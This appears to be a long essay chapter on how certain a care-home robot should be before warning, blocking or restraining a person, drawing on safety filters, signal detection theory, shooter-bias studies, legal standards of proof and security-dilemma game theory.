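Engineers have begun to build future learning into safety analysis. The worst-case safety controllers described earlier, also called *safety filters*, consider only where everyone is and how they could move. A *belief-space safety filter* also keeps track of the robot's probabilities and of how they will change as the person moves:

V(x, b) = min of {the safety margin now; max over the robot's moves, min over the person's moves, of V at the next x and b}

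Here x is everyone's position and motion, and b is the robot's belief. The person's possible moves are limited to those that fit some hypothesis above a set probability. The robot can therefore keep going if a dangerous person would have to reveal his intent while the robot still had time to react.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports a test with a simulated car and a person crossing the road. The car wasn't told whether the person was walking or riding a Segway, or which of nine places they were heading for. The person's controller had been trained to make the car fail, which makes this test closer to the corridor than any joystick study. In 1,000 runs, the car with the belief-space filter stayed safe 94.3% of the time and completed its task 99.8% of the time. With a filter that ignored beliefs and guarded against every possible move, it stayed safe 77.7% of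 the time and completed its task 37.6% of the time. The second filter was less safe in practice because both filters were neural network approximations.

The simulated person also learned to deceive the car. It moved in ways that kept the car's probabilities nearly even, so the car couldn't tell in time what it was facing.

Like the most-likely policy, a probability cut-off can make a robot ignore an unlikely but severe injury. In Hu's example, the filter stops guarding against a type of person once the probability of that type falls below 0.2. In the corridor, a robot with that cut-off would ignore the possibility of an attack at p = 0.19, even though waiting has an expected loss of 19 and blocking has about 8. The cut-off would have to be much lower for hypotheses in which someone could be severely injured.

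### When the numbers are wrong

One objection to all these methods is that an expected loss is only as accurate as the probabilities and losses used to calculate it. Hu's simulations give some idea of how much this matters. In 475 of a separate set of 20,000 runs, the person did something the car had ruled out. Of those 475 runs, 338 (71%) ended unsafely, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%).

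Hu therefore trains a second program to predict, from the starting situation, whether the car's inferences will be reliable. The car uses the belief-space filter only when they probably will be, and otherwise hands control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. This raised the safety rate that Hu could certify from 97.3% to 99.2%, though only against the opponent used in the simulation. The robot in the corridor has no driver to hand over to and no action that is safe whatever the man intends. It can instead replace its single value of p with a range, which guards against some errors but causes more false alarms.

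The objection applies to the other policies too, because they all use the loss figures, and the most-likely policy also needs p to be accurate enough to identify the more probable hypothesis.

Many errors also don't change what the robot does. If it estimates p as 0.3 when it should be 0.6, it will block the man at either value. Someone might reasonably set the loss for wrongly blocking him at 15 instead of 5. At p = 0.3, blocking would still be the best of the four actions in the table until that loss reached about 18.

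The dangerous errors are large and recurring. The loss from blocking a harmless man once is only 5. But if the robot blocks him because it misreads his gait, it will do so every time he crosses the corridor, and so will every other robot running the same software.

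## How certain must a robot be before it intervenes?

A robot that follows the expected-loss policy gets its thresholds from the loss table, so it doesn't need a separate rule about how certain to be. Conversely, anyone who sets a threshold by hand implicitly chooses a ratio between the losses.

### From losses to a threshold

Suppose the robot in the corridor can only wait or restrain the man. If he is attacking, waiting has a loss of 100 and restraint a loss of 10, so a miss adds M = 90. If he is harmless, restraint has a loss of 40 and waiting has none, so a false alarm adds F = 40. Restraint has the lower expected loss when

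p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Here the threshold is 40/(40 + 90), or about 0.31. Only the ratio of F to M matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold. It is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

A threshold of 0.31 is very low for seizing someone, since more than two thirds of the people the robot restrained at that level would be harmless. The figure is low because the only alternative is to do nothing. With all four actions available, the robot compares each action with the next milder one:

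| Step | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| From waiting to warning | 1 | 40 | 0.024 |
| From warning to blocking | 4 | 40 | 0.091 |
| From blocking to restraining | 35 | 10 | 0.778 |

So the robot waits below 0.024, warns up to 0.091, blocks up to 0.778 and uses force only above that.

Adding two mild options, a loudspeaker and blocking, raises the certainty needed for restraint from 0.31 to 0.78. Without them, restraint is credited with preventing nearly the whole injury. Blocking also prevents most of it, so restraint is then credited only with preventing 10 more points of injury than blocking does, while it does 35 points more harm to a man who meant nothing. If the robot had a loudspeaker but could not block, the threshold would be 0.44. An extra option can never lower the threshold for restraint, because restraint must also be better than that option.

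Better plans have the same effect. Calling out and then blocking the man if he keeps coming has an expected loss of 12 if he is attacking and 2 if he is harmless. If the robot can do that without losing time, it should restrain him immediately only when p is above 0.95. If one in ten of the attackers who ignore the shout strike before the robot reaches them, the threshold falls to 0.85.

This also means that how the robot treats a man under the formula depends on its equipment and surroundings. If a laundry trolley keeps the robot from getting between the two residents, it should seize him at 0.45, but if the path were clear, it should stand in his way instead. This is uncomfortable, but I don't think it is a mistake in the formula, because people also accept more force when nothing gentler would work. It is a reason for designers to spend money on wheels and loudspeakers, which give the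 robot gentler options, before grippers.

### How the thresholds move

Doubling the loss for wrongly restraining someone, from 40 to 80, raises the threshold for restraint from 0.78 to 0.88. Halving the loss, from 40 to 20, lowers the threshold to 0.6.

Changing the loss for blocking has a less intuitive effect. Suppose residents complain that the robot gets in their way, and the designers raise the loss for blocking a harmless man from 5 to 15. The threshold for blocking rises to p = 0.26, so the robot blocks people less often, as the residents wanted. But the threshold for restraint falls to 0.71, because blocking, the alternative to restraint, now has a higher expected loss. Designers who change one number in the table therefore need to check all the thresholds.

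The thresholds look low for the mild actions, but they are demanding when attacks are rare. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, give a formula for how strong the evidence has to be, which in the terms used here is:

required likelihood ratio = (F / M) × (harmless situations / attacks)

If 1 situation in 10,000 is an attack, the robot should call out only when its evidence is at least about 250 times as probable from an attacker as from a harmless person. That ratio must be at least 1,000 for blocking and 35,000 for restraint. The robot should therefore wait after one camera alarm, which has a ratio of 95, but it can block after two independent alarms, which have a combined ratio of about 9,000.

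### Misses against false alarms

*Signal detection theory* explains the trade-off in choosing a threshold for intervening. Suppose the robot scores every situation by how much it resembles an attack, and intervenes when the score is above a cut-off. Attacks score higher on average, but some harmless situations score higher than some attacks, so the robot will make mistakes wherever it puts the cut-off. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, call a detected attack a correct detection, and a harmless situation left alone a correct rejection. Lowering the cut-off turns some missed attacks into correct detections, but it also turns some correct rejections into false alarms, so moving the cut-off can't reduce both kinds of error at once.

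What reduces both is better discriminability. The usual measure is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the average score of attacks and the average score of harmless situations, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(share of attacks detected) − z(share of harmless situations that raise an alarm)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The table shows the trade-off for four values of d′.

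| d′ | False alarms if the robot misses 5% of attacks | Misses if it raises false alarms in 1% of harmless situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |

The imaginary detector used so far, which catches 95% of attacks with 1% false alarms, belongs in the bottom row and is more accurate than real tests usually are. Scurich and colleagues reprint published values of d′ for a range of tests: 0.8 for eyewitnesses recognising faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test and at most 2.7 for lie detectors. They say values of 3 or more are rare. Ganesh's best result on violent videos, an AUC of 0.96, corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5 under the same assumptions.

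Combining d′ with the ladder shows how often a robot would act during a real attack. The next table assumes that 1 situation in 10,000 is an attack and that the robot applies the thresholds derived above to a single score.

| d′ | Warns or does more | Blocks or restrains | Restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.7% | Almost never |
| 3 | 37% | 21% | 2% |
| 4 | 73% | 61% | 27% |

With a d′ of 2, the robot waits through 96% of attacks. Given the losses in the table, waiting is the right choice, because catching more attacks would mean disturbing too many people who are doing nothing wrong. The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because they depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores are unlikely to fit well, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch more attacks. The robot needs better evidence, or it has to watch in places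 and at times where attacks are more common.

Lynn and Barrett (2014) similarly argue that someone for whom missing a threat would be very bad may treat even a mild scowl as anger, while someone who would be embarrassed by a false accusation should treat only a clear scowl that way. The harder they find it to tell angry faces from others, the further they should lean towards the answer that would do less harm if wrong.

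### What the shooter experiments measured

Psychologists have used signal detection theory to test whether people apply the same threshold to everyone. In Correll, Park and colleagues' *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), participants played a video game in which a man appeared holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a phone. They had 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Half of the men were Black and half White, and half of each group were armed.

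In the game, players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for not shooting him. They gained 5 points for not shooting an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting him. M was therefore 50 and F was 25, so a player who wanted the most points should have shot whenever the probability of a gun was above one third, whatever the man's race.

The players were 127 civilians from Denver, 124 Denver police officers, and 113 officers from 14 states attending a training seminar. Civilians used a lower cut-off for Black men than for White men, so they needed less evidence before shooting Black men. Among Denver officers the difference was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.07), and in the national sample there was essentially none. Officers were also better at telling guns from other objects, with a d′ of about 3.5, against about 3.2 for civilians. All three groups were slower to decide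 not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, so the officers seem to have had the same racial associations as civilians but mostly kept them from affecting whether they shot.

Later results are mixed. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* describes an analysis of 42 such studies by Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin, which found that people were more likely to have a lower threshold for shooting Black targets. *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2023) found no bias when players had 630 milliseconds to respond, but a biased threshold when they had 850. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 German police officers and 237 civilians and found a lower threshold for men who looked Arab than for White men. This time the police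 were no better than the civilians. Stelter and colleagues also mention studies that found no bias, and one that found a bias in favour of Black targets.

A player may use a lower cut-off for Black men because the player thinks shooting an unarmed Black man is a smaller loss, or because the player expects Black men to be armed more often. The experiments can't separate these explanations, since the required likelihood ratio depends on both the losses and the base rate. Neither would be justified in this game, because the points and the share of armed men were the same for both groups.

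The bias may lie somewhere other than the threshold. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, object that signal detection theory treats the choice as if it were made from a single glance. In their model, evidence builds up over time until it reaches a boundary for "shoot" or "don't shoot". A biased player might start closer to the "shoot" boundary, or might start in the middle and take in the evidence differently depending on the man's race. When they blurred the objects, which makes guns harder to recognise, a signal detection analysis misleadingly showed a shift in the threshold.

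*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (2025) applied this kind of model to 659 Milwaukee officers who responded to realistic video scenes with a handgun. Mistaken shootings of unarmed people were more common when the suspect was Black than when he was White, though this held only for suspects who weren't behaving antagonistically. The difference came from how officers processed evidence once they could see the object the suspect was holding, and there was no initial bias towards shooting. I think this is better evidence about police than results from a button-pressing game, though it comes from one department.

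A robot can be biased in its threshold for intervening or in its estimates of intent, and the two biases need different repairs. An engineer can look up the threshold in the code and make it the same for everyone. But if the robot overestimates how likely people with Parkinson's disease are to intend harm, it will still block them more often under an equal threshold, and the engineer has to fix the estimates.

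### A threshold set before the mission

Military robotics offers a worked-out design with a fixed threshold. Arkin, who argued that robots can afford to hold their fire, built an *ethical governor* with Ulam and Duncan in 2009. It is a piece of software between the part of an armed robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It works in four steps:

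1. The robot's perception system assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a certainty λ. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not fire, but it can use tactics to gain certainty.
2. The governor checks a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, it suppresses the attack.
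3. It checks whether any order actually requires force. If none does, it again suppresses the attack.
4. It searches for the weapon and the release point that would do the least harm to bystanders. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, the robot doesn't fire.

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan tried this on a simulated drone. In one run, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stopped the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected points for releasing the bomb that would have damaged the hospital and chose one that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

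These runs tested whether the software follows its rules but not the threshold τ, because the drone had already identified its targets with confidence both times. So they don't show what the governor does when λ is low, whether identifications with a λ of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten, or what τ should be. The weapon figures were invented, and the designers acknowledged assuming that robots would one day be able to recognise targets accurately and quantify their uncertainty.

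The design also makes inaction the default, which suits a drone on a hunting mission better than a robot in the corridor. The corridor robot would need both a rule against using force below τ and the rest of the ladder to decide when to shout or stand in the way.

### Robots that defend patients

The case closest to the corridor is a robot that carries wounded soldiers off the battlefield. Under the Geneva Conventions, military medics may carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients against unlawful attack. Retter (2024) argues in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms?* that rescue robots should be able to do the same, provided that designers set a high threshold of certainty before the robot uses force, but does not give a number for that threshold.

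One of Retter's reasons is that the robot has to tell an attack from other hostile acts. An enemy soldier who walks up to capture the robot and its patient, or to check that it is doing medical work, is acting lawfully, and the robot is not allowed to resist. If it shoots that soldier, it could lose its legal protection, which would put later patients at risk too, so F in the formula is large.

The complexity of the law and the confusion of battlefields, also offered as reasons for a high threshold, don't support one by themselves. Confusion should already make p middling, and what the robot should do then still depends on the losses. If shooting were the only way to save the patient, a confused robot with a high threshold would let many patients die.

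The better argument for restraint is that the robot can call out, use non-lethal weapons, or shield the patient with its body, and shoot only after coming under fire. A robot that shields the patient well gains little by shooting. In the corridor case, if better armour or a wider body cut the loss from blocking a real attacker from 20 to 12, the probability of an attack above which the robot should shoot would rise from 0.78 to 0.95.

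### Standards of proof

Courts also have to decide how certain is certain enough. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed reading the standard of proof as a threshold of this kind. A juror should convict if the probability of guilt is higher than

1 / (1 + loss from acquitting a guilty person / loss from convicting an innocent one)

which is F/(F + M) in another form. In an ordinary civil case, a mistake in favour of either side is about equally bad, so the threshold is one half, and this fits the usual standard of "more likely than not". The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91.

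American law has a similar ladder. The police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them, and a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A threshold of 0.78 for restraint would be stricter than the civil standard and looser than most readings of the criminal one. That is defensible because holding someone for a minute does far less damage than a prison sentence, and because a court can take months to decide, while a robot that waits may let someone get hurt.

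Laurence Tribe, one of Kaplan's critics, argued in 1971 that it is corrosive for a legal system to announce how large a risk of convicting the innocent it is willing to accept. Judges have also been reluctant to set numbers, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that probable cause can't be turned into a percentage. A jury can apply a phrase like "reasonable doubt" without settling on a number, but whatever a robot's program does will amount to some threshold. Keeping that threshold secret would protect the robot's maker from criticism without making the people around the robot any safer.

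The other objection is that Kaplan's formula makes the standard of proof vary from one defendant to the next. If a violent man is more dangerous to release, M is larger, so the formula lets the jury convict him on weaker evidence than it would need for a less dangerous defendant. Many lawyers find that unjust. I think the objection is right about trials, which are partly meant to give everyone charged with the same crime the same protection. For the robot, whether the threshold should vary depends on why the losses differ. It is reasonable to demand more certainty before seizing a man who is unsteady and likely to break a hip, and to block a blow with less certainty when the other resident is frail and would be hurt more by it. But nobody should lower the threshold for a man because the staff dislike him and care less if he gets hurt.

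### Fixed numbers and changing stakes

The ladder's thresholds are right only for its loss table. When the man was carrying a rolled-up newspaper and a swat counted as a loss of 5, the threshold for warning was 0.33, compared with 0.024 for the footrest, so waiting was better than warning at p = 0.3. A robot that kept the footrest's thresholds would block a man for waving a newspaper. The objection that fixed thresholds ignore the stakes is therefore correct, and the obvious answer is to give the robot the formula and let it calculate thresholds for each situation.

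But a robot that estimates the stakes can get them wrong, and a large enough M will justify almost anything. Suppose it decides that the attack would be 40 times as bad as the one in the table, perhaps because it has mistaken the footrest for a bomb. If blocking still stops four attacks in five and the losses from restraint stay the same, the threshold for restraint drops from 0.78 to 0.04. The same mistake probably raises p as well, so misreading one object pushes the robot towards force in two ways and makes Cheney's 1% doctrine tempting.

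One compromise is to let the thresholds for warning and blocking vary with the stakes, but never let the threshold for force fall below a fixed minimum. With the original losses, a minimum of 0.9 would change what the robot does only when p is between 0.78 and 0.9, and would raise the expected loss by at most 5.5. If the stakes really were 40 times as high, it would raise the expected loss far more. I would accept that in a care home, where footrests are much more common than bombs.

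### Cliff edges

A robot that uses a threshold treats nearly identical people very differently. If it estimates a 0.77 probability that a man intends to injure someone, it stands in his way, but at 0.79 it grabs him.

This hardly affects expected loss. Blocking and seizing are equally good at the threshold, so a robot that picks the wrong one at 0.77 or 0.79 adds less than 1 to its expected loss. But if the man is harmless, being seized is 35 worse for him than being blocked. The ladder helps somewhat, because a robot that could only wait or restrain would jump from 0 to 40 in one step, but the last step is still by far the largest.

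Using a single threshold also causes a practical problem. If p fluctuates between 0.77 and 0.79 because of camera noise, the robot will seize the man, let go and seize him again. Using one threshold to start and a lower one to stop prevents this. For example, the robot might seize him only when p is above 0.85 and release him only when it falls below 0.7.

The robot could also avoid a sharp threshold by choosing at random, so that a slightly higher p means a slightly higher chance of restraint. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) does something like this at airports. According to Scurich and colleagues, passengers with better risk scores have a higher chance of a quicker security check, but no score guarantees one. This is meant to deter terrorists, who can't exploit an unreliable pattern. Randomizing makes sense when the inconvenience is mild and an opponent studies the system.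 In the corridor, it would mean sometimes using force when blocking is clearly better. It would also be harder to justify to the person restrained, because "you were selected at random" is a worse explanation than "the robot was 79% sure".

### Who chooses the numbers

Any threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who tells a robot to block, and to use force only when it is "95% sure", is treating wrongly using force as 19 times as bad as wrongly holding back, though few designers would describe the threshold that way.

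The judgement is even harder to see when a standard statistical procedure sets the cut-off. In an introductory example, Scurich and colleagues choose the score that maximises the share of dangerous passengers caught plus the share of safe passengers cleared. That cut-off catches 70% of the dangerous passengers and flags 18.3% of the others. If only 1 passenger in 10,000 were dangerous, this method would be best only for someone who thought a miss 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. They do consider the losses from each kind of error later, and they call the choice of trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment".

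The remedy is to publish the loss table along with the thresholds. It is much easier to argue sensibly about whether holding down a harmless old man is 40% as bad as a severe injury than about whether a threshold should be 0.778.

Someone has to set the threshold for intervening, and the people best placed technically to do it have the wrong incentives. If courts hold a manufacturer liable when its robot injures someone but not when it stands by, the manufacturer will want a high threshold. A care home that fears being sued for neglect will want a low one. In Arkin's design, two people must give special permission to change the laws of war stored in the robot's memory, but the thresholds are set afresh for each mission, which gives whoever plans the mission a lot of discretion.

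In a care home, the residents have the strongest claim to decide how certain the robot must be, because any of them might be the man with the footrest or the woman in the wheelchair. Engineers should supply the facts, such as how often a shout stops an attacker. A majority vote isn't quite enough, though. Someone with Parkinson's disease is more likely than the others to be mistaken for an attacker, and would reasonably want a higher threshold than people who walk steadily and never expect the robot to notice them. A regulator could set a minimum certainty for using force and let each home's residents set the thresholds for shouting and blocking.

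## What changes when people respond to the robot's policy?

Once a care home publishes its robot's thresholds, or residents have watched the robot for a few weeks, people can predict what it will do. Some may become afraid of it, and others may work out how to get past it. In the calculations so far, the man in the corridor has a fixed intention that the robot has to discover. But what he does with the footrest may depend on what he expects the robot to do. If so, how good a policy is depends on how people respond to it.

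### The householder and the burglar

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other is afraid of him, and so on.

Suppose each can hold or strike, with the losses below. They have their own scale, since only their ratios matter.

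| Loss to you | The other holds | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold | 0 | 10 |
| You strike | 1 | 6 |

If r is the risk that the other strikes, the expected losses are:

- Hold: 10r
- Strike: 6r + 1 × (1 − r) = 1 + 5r

A peaceful person does better by holding as long as r, the chance that the other person strikes, is below 0.2. If 5% of people are hostile and always strike, and everyone else holds, then r is 0.05. A peaceful person's expected loss is then 0.5 from holding and 1.25 from striking.

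Now suppose that a share s of the peaceful people assume the worst and strike. Each of them adds to the risk, which becomes 0.05 + 0.95s and reaches 0.2 when s is about 16%. Above that share, striking is the best reply for everyone, so all the peaceful people strike. Their expected loss rises from 0.5 to 6, although nobody has become more hostile.

The householder also has to consider what the burglar thinks the householder thinks, and so on without end. The standard way to handle this regress comes from *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967). In a *Bayesian game*, a lottery first gives each player a *type*, such as hostile or peaceful. Each player sees only their own type, but both know the odds of the lottery. A solution, called a *Bayesian equilibrium*, gives every type a rule for acting, such that no type could lower its expected loss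 by acting differently while the others keep to their rules. The game above has two equilibria, one in which the peaceful types all hold and one in which they all strike.

Schelling found that when both players know the basic risks, the chain of "he thinks that I think" adds nothing. He assumed that players hold if both can see that holding is best for both. His version had different payoffs and a tipping point of 0.5. Both players held when each had a 20% risk of attacking for no good reason, but both attacked when one had an 80% risk and the other had none.

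That is reassuring, but a care home may not meet the conditions. A resident with dementia doesn't know how likely a robot is to seize him, and he may greatly overestimate the odds.

### How fear spreads

In the example, all the peaceful people have the same tipping point. Real people differ, and Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how differences can spread fear. Take 100 people:

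- 5 are hostile and always strike.
- 6 strike if the risk is above 4%.
- 12 strike if it is above 10%.
- 77 strike if it is above 20%, like the householder.

The hostile people alone create a 5% risk of attack, which is enough to make the 6 most nervous people strike. That raises the risk to 11%, so the next 12 strike. The risk is then 23%, and everyone else strikes too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if people's types vary in certain ways, conflict can be certain no matter how rare the hostile types are.

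Talking can break this chain, even though anyone can lie. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes an equilibrium in which each player first says "Hawk" or "Dove". People with middling tipping points say "Hawk", because they most want to know what the other will do. Peaceful people say "Dove", and so do hostile people, who hope to catch the peaceful ones off guard. Two players who both say "Hawk" leave each other alone, since neither is hostile. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", they fight. In the example, if the 18 people in the middle identified themselves, only 5 of the remaining 82 (about 6%) would be hostile, so the 77 peaceful people could safely hold with each other. When hostile types are rare enough and striking first brings little advantage, talk can reduce the chance of conflict from certainty to almost nothing.

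Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that talk doesn't help when the problem is a faulty alarm. Schelling had already analysed that case. A country that fears a surprise attack makes its warning system more sensitive, so it becomes more likely to attack by mistake. That gives the other side a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Schelling compares this to two armed men who make each other more nervous.

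If a robot lowers its threshold for using force when people seem dangerous, and people react to the robot in the same way, each makes the other more likely to use force. Suppose a robot and a resident each start with a 5% chance of using force by mistake, and each adds half of the other's current chance to that 5%. Both chances settle at 10%. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 50%, and if each adds all of it, they rise to 100%.

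### When people are afraid of the robot

Most people have no such history with robots, but they may still hit one. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, explain that American law generally lets a person use force if they reasonably believe physical harm is imminent and their response is proportionate. The belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues argue that destroying a robot can be a proportionate response even to a minor threat, because a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself.

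In the game, people are much quicker to strike when hitting a harmless robot carries a smaller loss. If that loss is 0.1 instead of 1, a frightened person should strike once the risk of being seized exceeds about 2.4%, rather than 20%.

The examples in the article are hypothetical but plausible. A robot follows a tired woman home at night at a constant, polite distance and then speeds up to pass her. A legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and enters its "safe mode" by sitting down, which alarms the person. Some gestures have an agreed meaning between people, but robots have no gesture that everyone understands. In the American case *Rowe v. United States*, Rowe kicked a man and stepped back, and the man came at him with a knife. Stepping back restored Rowe's right to defend himself because people understand it as leaving a fight.

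Zhu and colleagues leave out care robots because they expect people close to these robots to be trained or familiar with them. That is doubtful for a resident who doesn't remember seeing the robot yesterday.

His fear can also mislead the robot. Suppose it moves to block the man in the corridor at p = 0.3, and he raises the footrest. Perhaps 60% of attackers would do this. Among harmless men, 5% would do it if nobody were approaching them, but 40% would if a robot were. A robot that ignores its own effect uses the 5% and raises p to 0.84, which is above its 0.78 threshold for restraint, so it seizes him. With the correct 40%, p is only 0.39 and the robot keeps blocking him. If residents who saw him seized became more frightened, so that 60% of harmless men raised whatever they were holding when a robot approached, the gesture would no longer help the robot distinguish them from attackers.

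The political scientist Robert Jervis made this mistake famous in international relations with *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which describes how the measures a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive may assume that others know it too, and then take any objection as a sign of guilt. When the US Senate discussed the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered such objections with a line from the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

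MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describes Jervis's *spiral model*, in which one side punishes the other in the false belief that this will improve its behaviour. The other side becomes angry or afraid and more aggressive, so the first side concludes that the punishment was too mild. Other MIT OpenCourseWare notes reserve the term for conflicts driven by misperception and use "security dilemma" for those that arise from competition for security. The difference matters to an engineer because better estimates would stop the robot from misreading the raised footrest but might not stop the householder and the burglar, who may both estimate the risk correctly and still shoot. Only changing the losses, or what each expects of the other, would help them.

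### Getting past the robot

A calm attacker can use the robot's policy against it. Earlier, the robot took a footrest held at shoulder height as evidence of an attack because 65% of attackers and 8% of harmless men would hold it that way. If attackers learn this and only 20% of them still do it, the robot's old figures are wrong in both directions:

| What the robot sees | p with the old figures | Correct p |
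|---|---|---|
| Footrest raised | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Footrest not raised | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The robot now overestimates the danger from men who raise the footrest, most of whom are harmless. It also waits when the footrest stays down, although a p of 0.04 is above its threshold for calling out. An attacker can stay just under that threshold and get close to the wheelchair without the robot calling out.

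An attacker can also pretend to give up. Suppose p = 0.3 and the man stops when the robot calls out. If 40% of attackers and 80% of harmless men stop, and a quarter of the attackers who stop are pretending, the probability that he is still dangerous is about 0.04, so the robot can back off a little and keep watching. But if it always leaves when someone stops, attackers have a reason to stop and wait for it to go. If all the attackers who stopped were pretending, the probability would be about 0.18, and the robot should stay between him and the wheelchair. It still shouldn't ignore stopping, because then frightened people would have no way to show that they are harmless.

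People can also fake an attack. Two people could stage a fight to draw the robot away from someone else, or a resident could shout that his neighbour has a knife to get the robot to grab the neighbour. Faked attacks also make real ones harder to recognise. When 1 situation in 10,000 was an attack, independent alarms from the robot's camera and microphone gave p, the probability of a real attack, as 47%. If 1 situation in 1,000 is a staged attack that sets off both alarms as often as a real one does, p falls to about 8%. The robot should then call out instead of blocking, even when the attack is real.

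Third parties can provoke a fight even when everyone knows they want one. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a provocative statement from an extremist who openly prefers conflict makes both sides more likely to fight. Neither side can safely ignore the statement alone, because each expects the other to react. In the corridor, a bystander who yells "He's going to hit her!" could make the man expect the robot to charge at him, and he might swing first.

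Most residents who hit others are not trying to learn how the robot behaves. Many have dementia, and some are frightened. The people most likely to learn this are those who see the robot every day and have something to hide, such as a carer who handles residents roughly.

### Showing that the robot is harmless

One remedy is for the robot to signal its intentions. Zhu and colleagues suggest standard light colours and robots that people can hear coming. But a light is easy to miss, and people may not understand the language of a spoken message. Copying human manners may not work either. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot more trustworthy when it approached quickly, but a human more trustworthy when approaching slowly.

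A signal is also more convincing if a dangerous robot couldn't send it. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* argues that states often have to make themselves more vulnerable to attack to prove that they want only security. A robot could do the same with soft arms, a low top speed or a weak grip. If softer arms cut the loss from being seized while standing still from 10 to 7, and the loss from a struggle stayed at 6, the tipping point for hitting the robot would rise from 2.4% to about 9%.

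The robot can accept being vulnerable because it can survive a blow or be repaired. Jervis argues that a state that can survive a first strike can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting at the first sign of menace. The woman in the wheelchair can't safely wait in the same way, and she bears the added risk from the robot's weaker grip. At p = 0.9, limiting the robot to blocking raises the expected loss by 5.5. This is a reasonable tradeoff in a care home because p is rarely that high.

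Schelling adds that protecting the other side can be in your own interest, even if you have to provide the protection yourself. In his analogy, two distrustful partners each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. The equivalent for a robot might be a large stop button that anyone can press, although an attacker could press it too.

Another remedy is to commit the robot to a mild first move, such as always calling out before it touches anyone. People who know this rule needn't fear being grabbed without warning, and a prankster can provoke only a shout. A robot can make this commitment more credibly than a government can, because an inspector can test its program and later check that nobody has changed it. Government leaders, as Jervis points out, can't bind their successors. Software updates weaken the robot's commitment unless someone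 inspects them too.

Attackers who know the robot always warns first may start closer, where calling out first works less well than blocking at once. The rule therefore needs an exception that lets the robot block without warning, but do nothing more, when someone is already within arm's reach. People would still know that the robot never seizes anyone without warning.

Jervis also recommends dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that each side can see how the other behaves before risking more. A robot could roll forward a metre, stop and watch the man's reaction. This takes time, so it is better suited to an argument that is slowly escalating than to a man who is walking fast.

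### Keeping attackers guessing

Unpredictable checks make it harder for an attacker to stay just below a threshold. The robot could approach a random tenth of the people it sees, however harmless they look. Over 10,000 encounters, one of them an attack, calling out a warning to those 1,000 people would have a loss of about 1,000. That is ten times the loss from the attack, so the warnings wouldn't be worthwhile even if they stopped every attacker. If the robot only said good morning, with a loss of 0.01 each time, the total would be 10, and the checks would be worthwhile if they prevented more than one attack in ten. Random checks are therefore worth considering only if they are barely noticeable, or in places where attacks are far more common.

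In Baliga and Sjöström's model of weapons inspections, whether secrecy can prevent conflict depends on whether you know what kind of opponent you face. A greedy opponent attacks if he thinks you are weak, and a fearful one attacks if he thinks you are strong. If you know which you face, you benefit from showing him the truth whenever it would calm or deter him, so he can infer the truth when you stay silent. If you don't know, keeping him in doubt may keep either kind from attacking.

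Suppose half of a company's robots can restrain people and nobody can tell which. A calculating attacker gives up if the chance of being restrained is at least 30%, and a frightened resident lashes out if it is above 60%. At 50%, both leave the robot alone. If the company revealed which robots can restrain people, attackers would choose the others, and frightened residents would hit the ones that can. But if residents lashed out at anything above 20%, which seems more likely in a care home, any share of these robots high enough to deter attackers would also make residents lash out.

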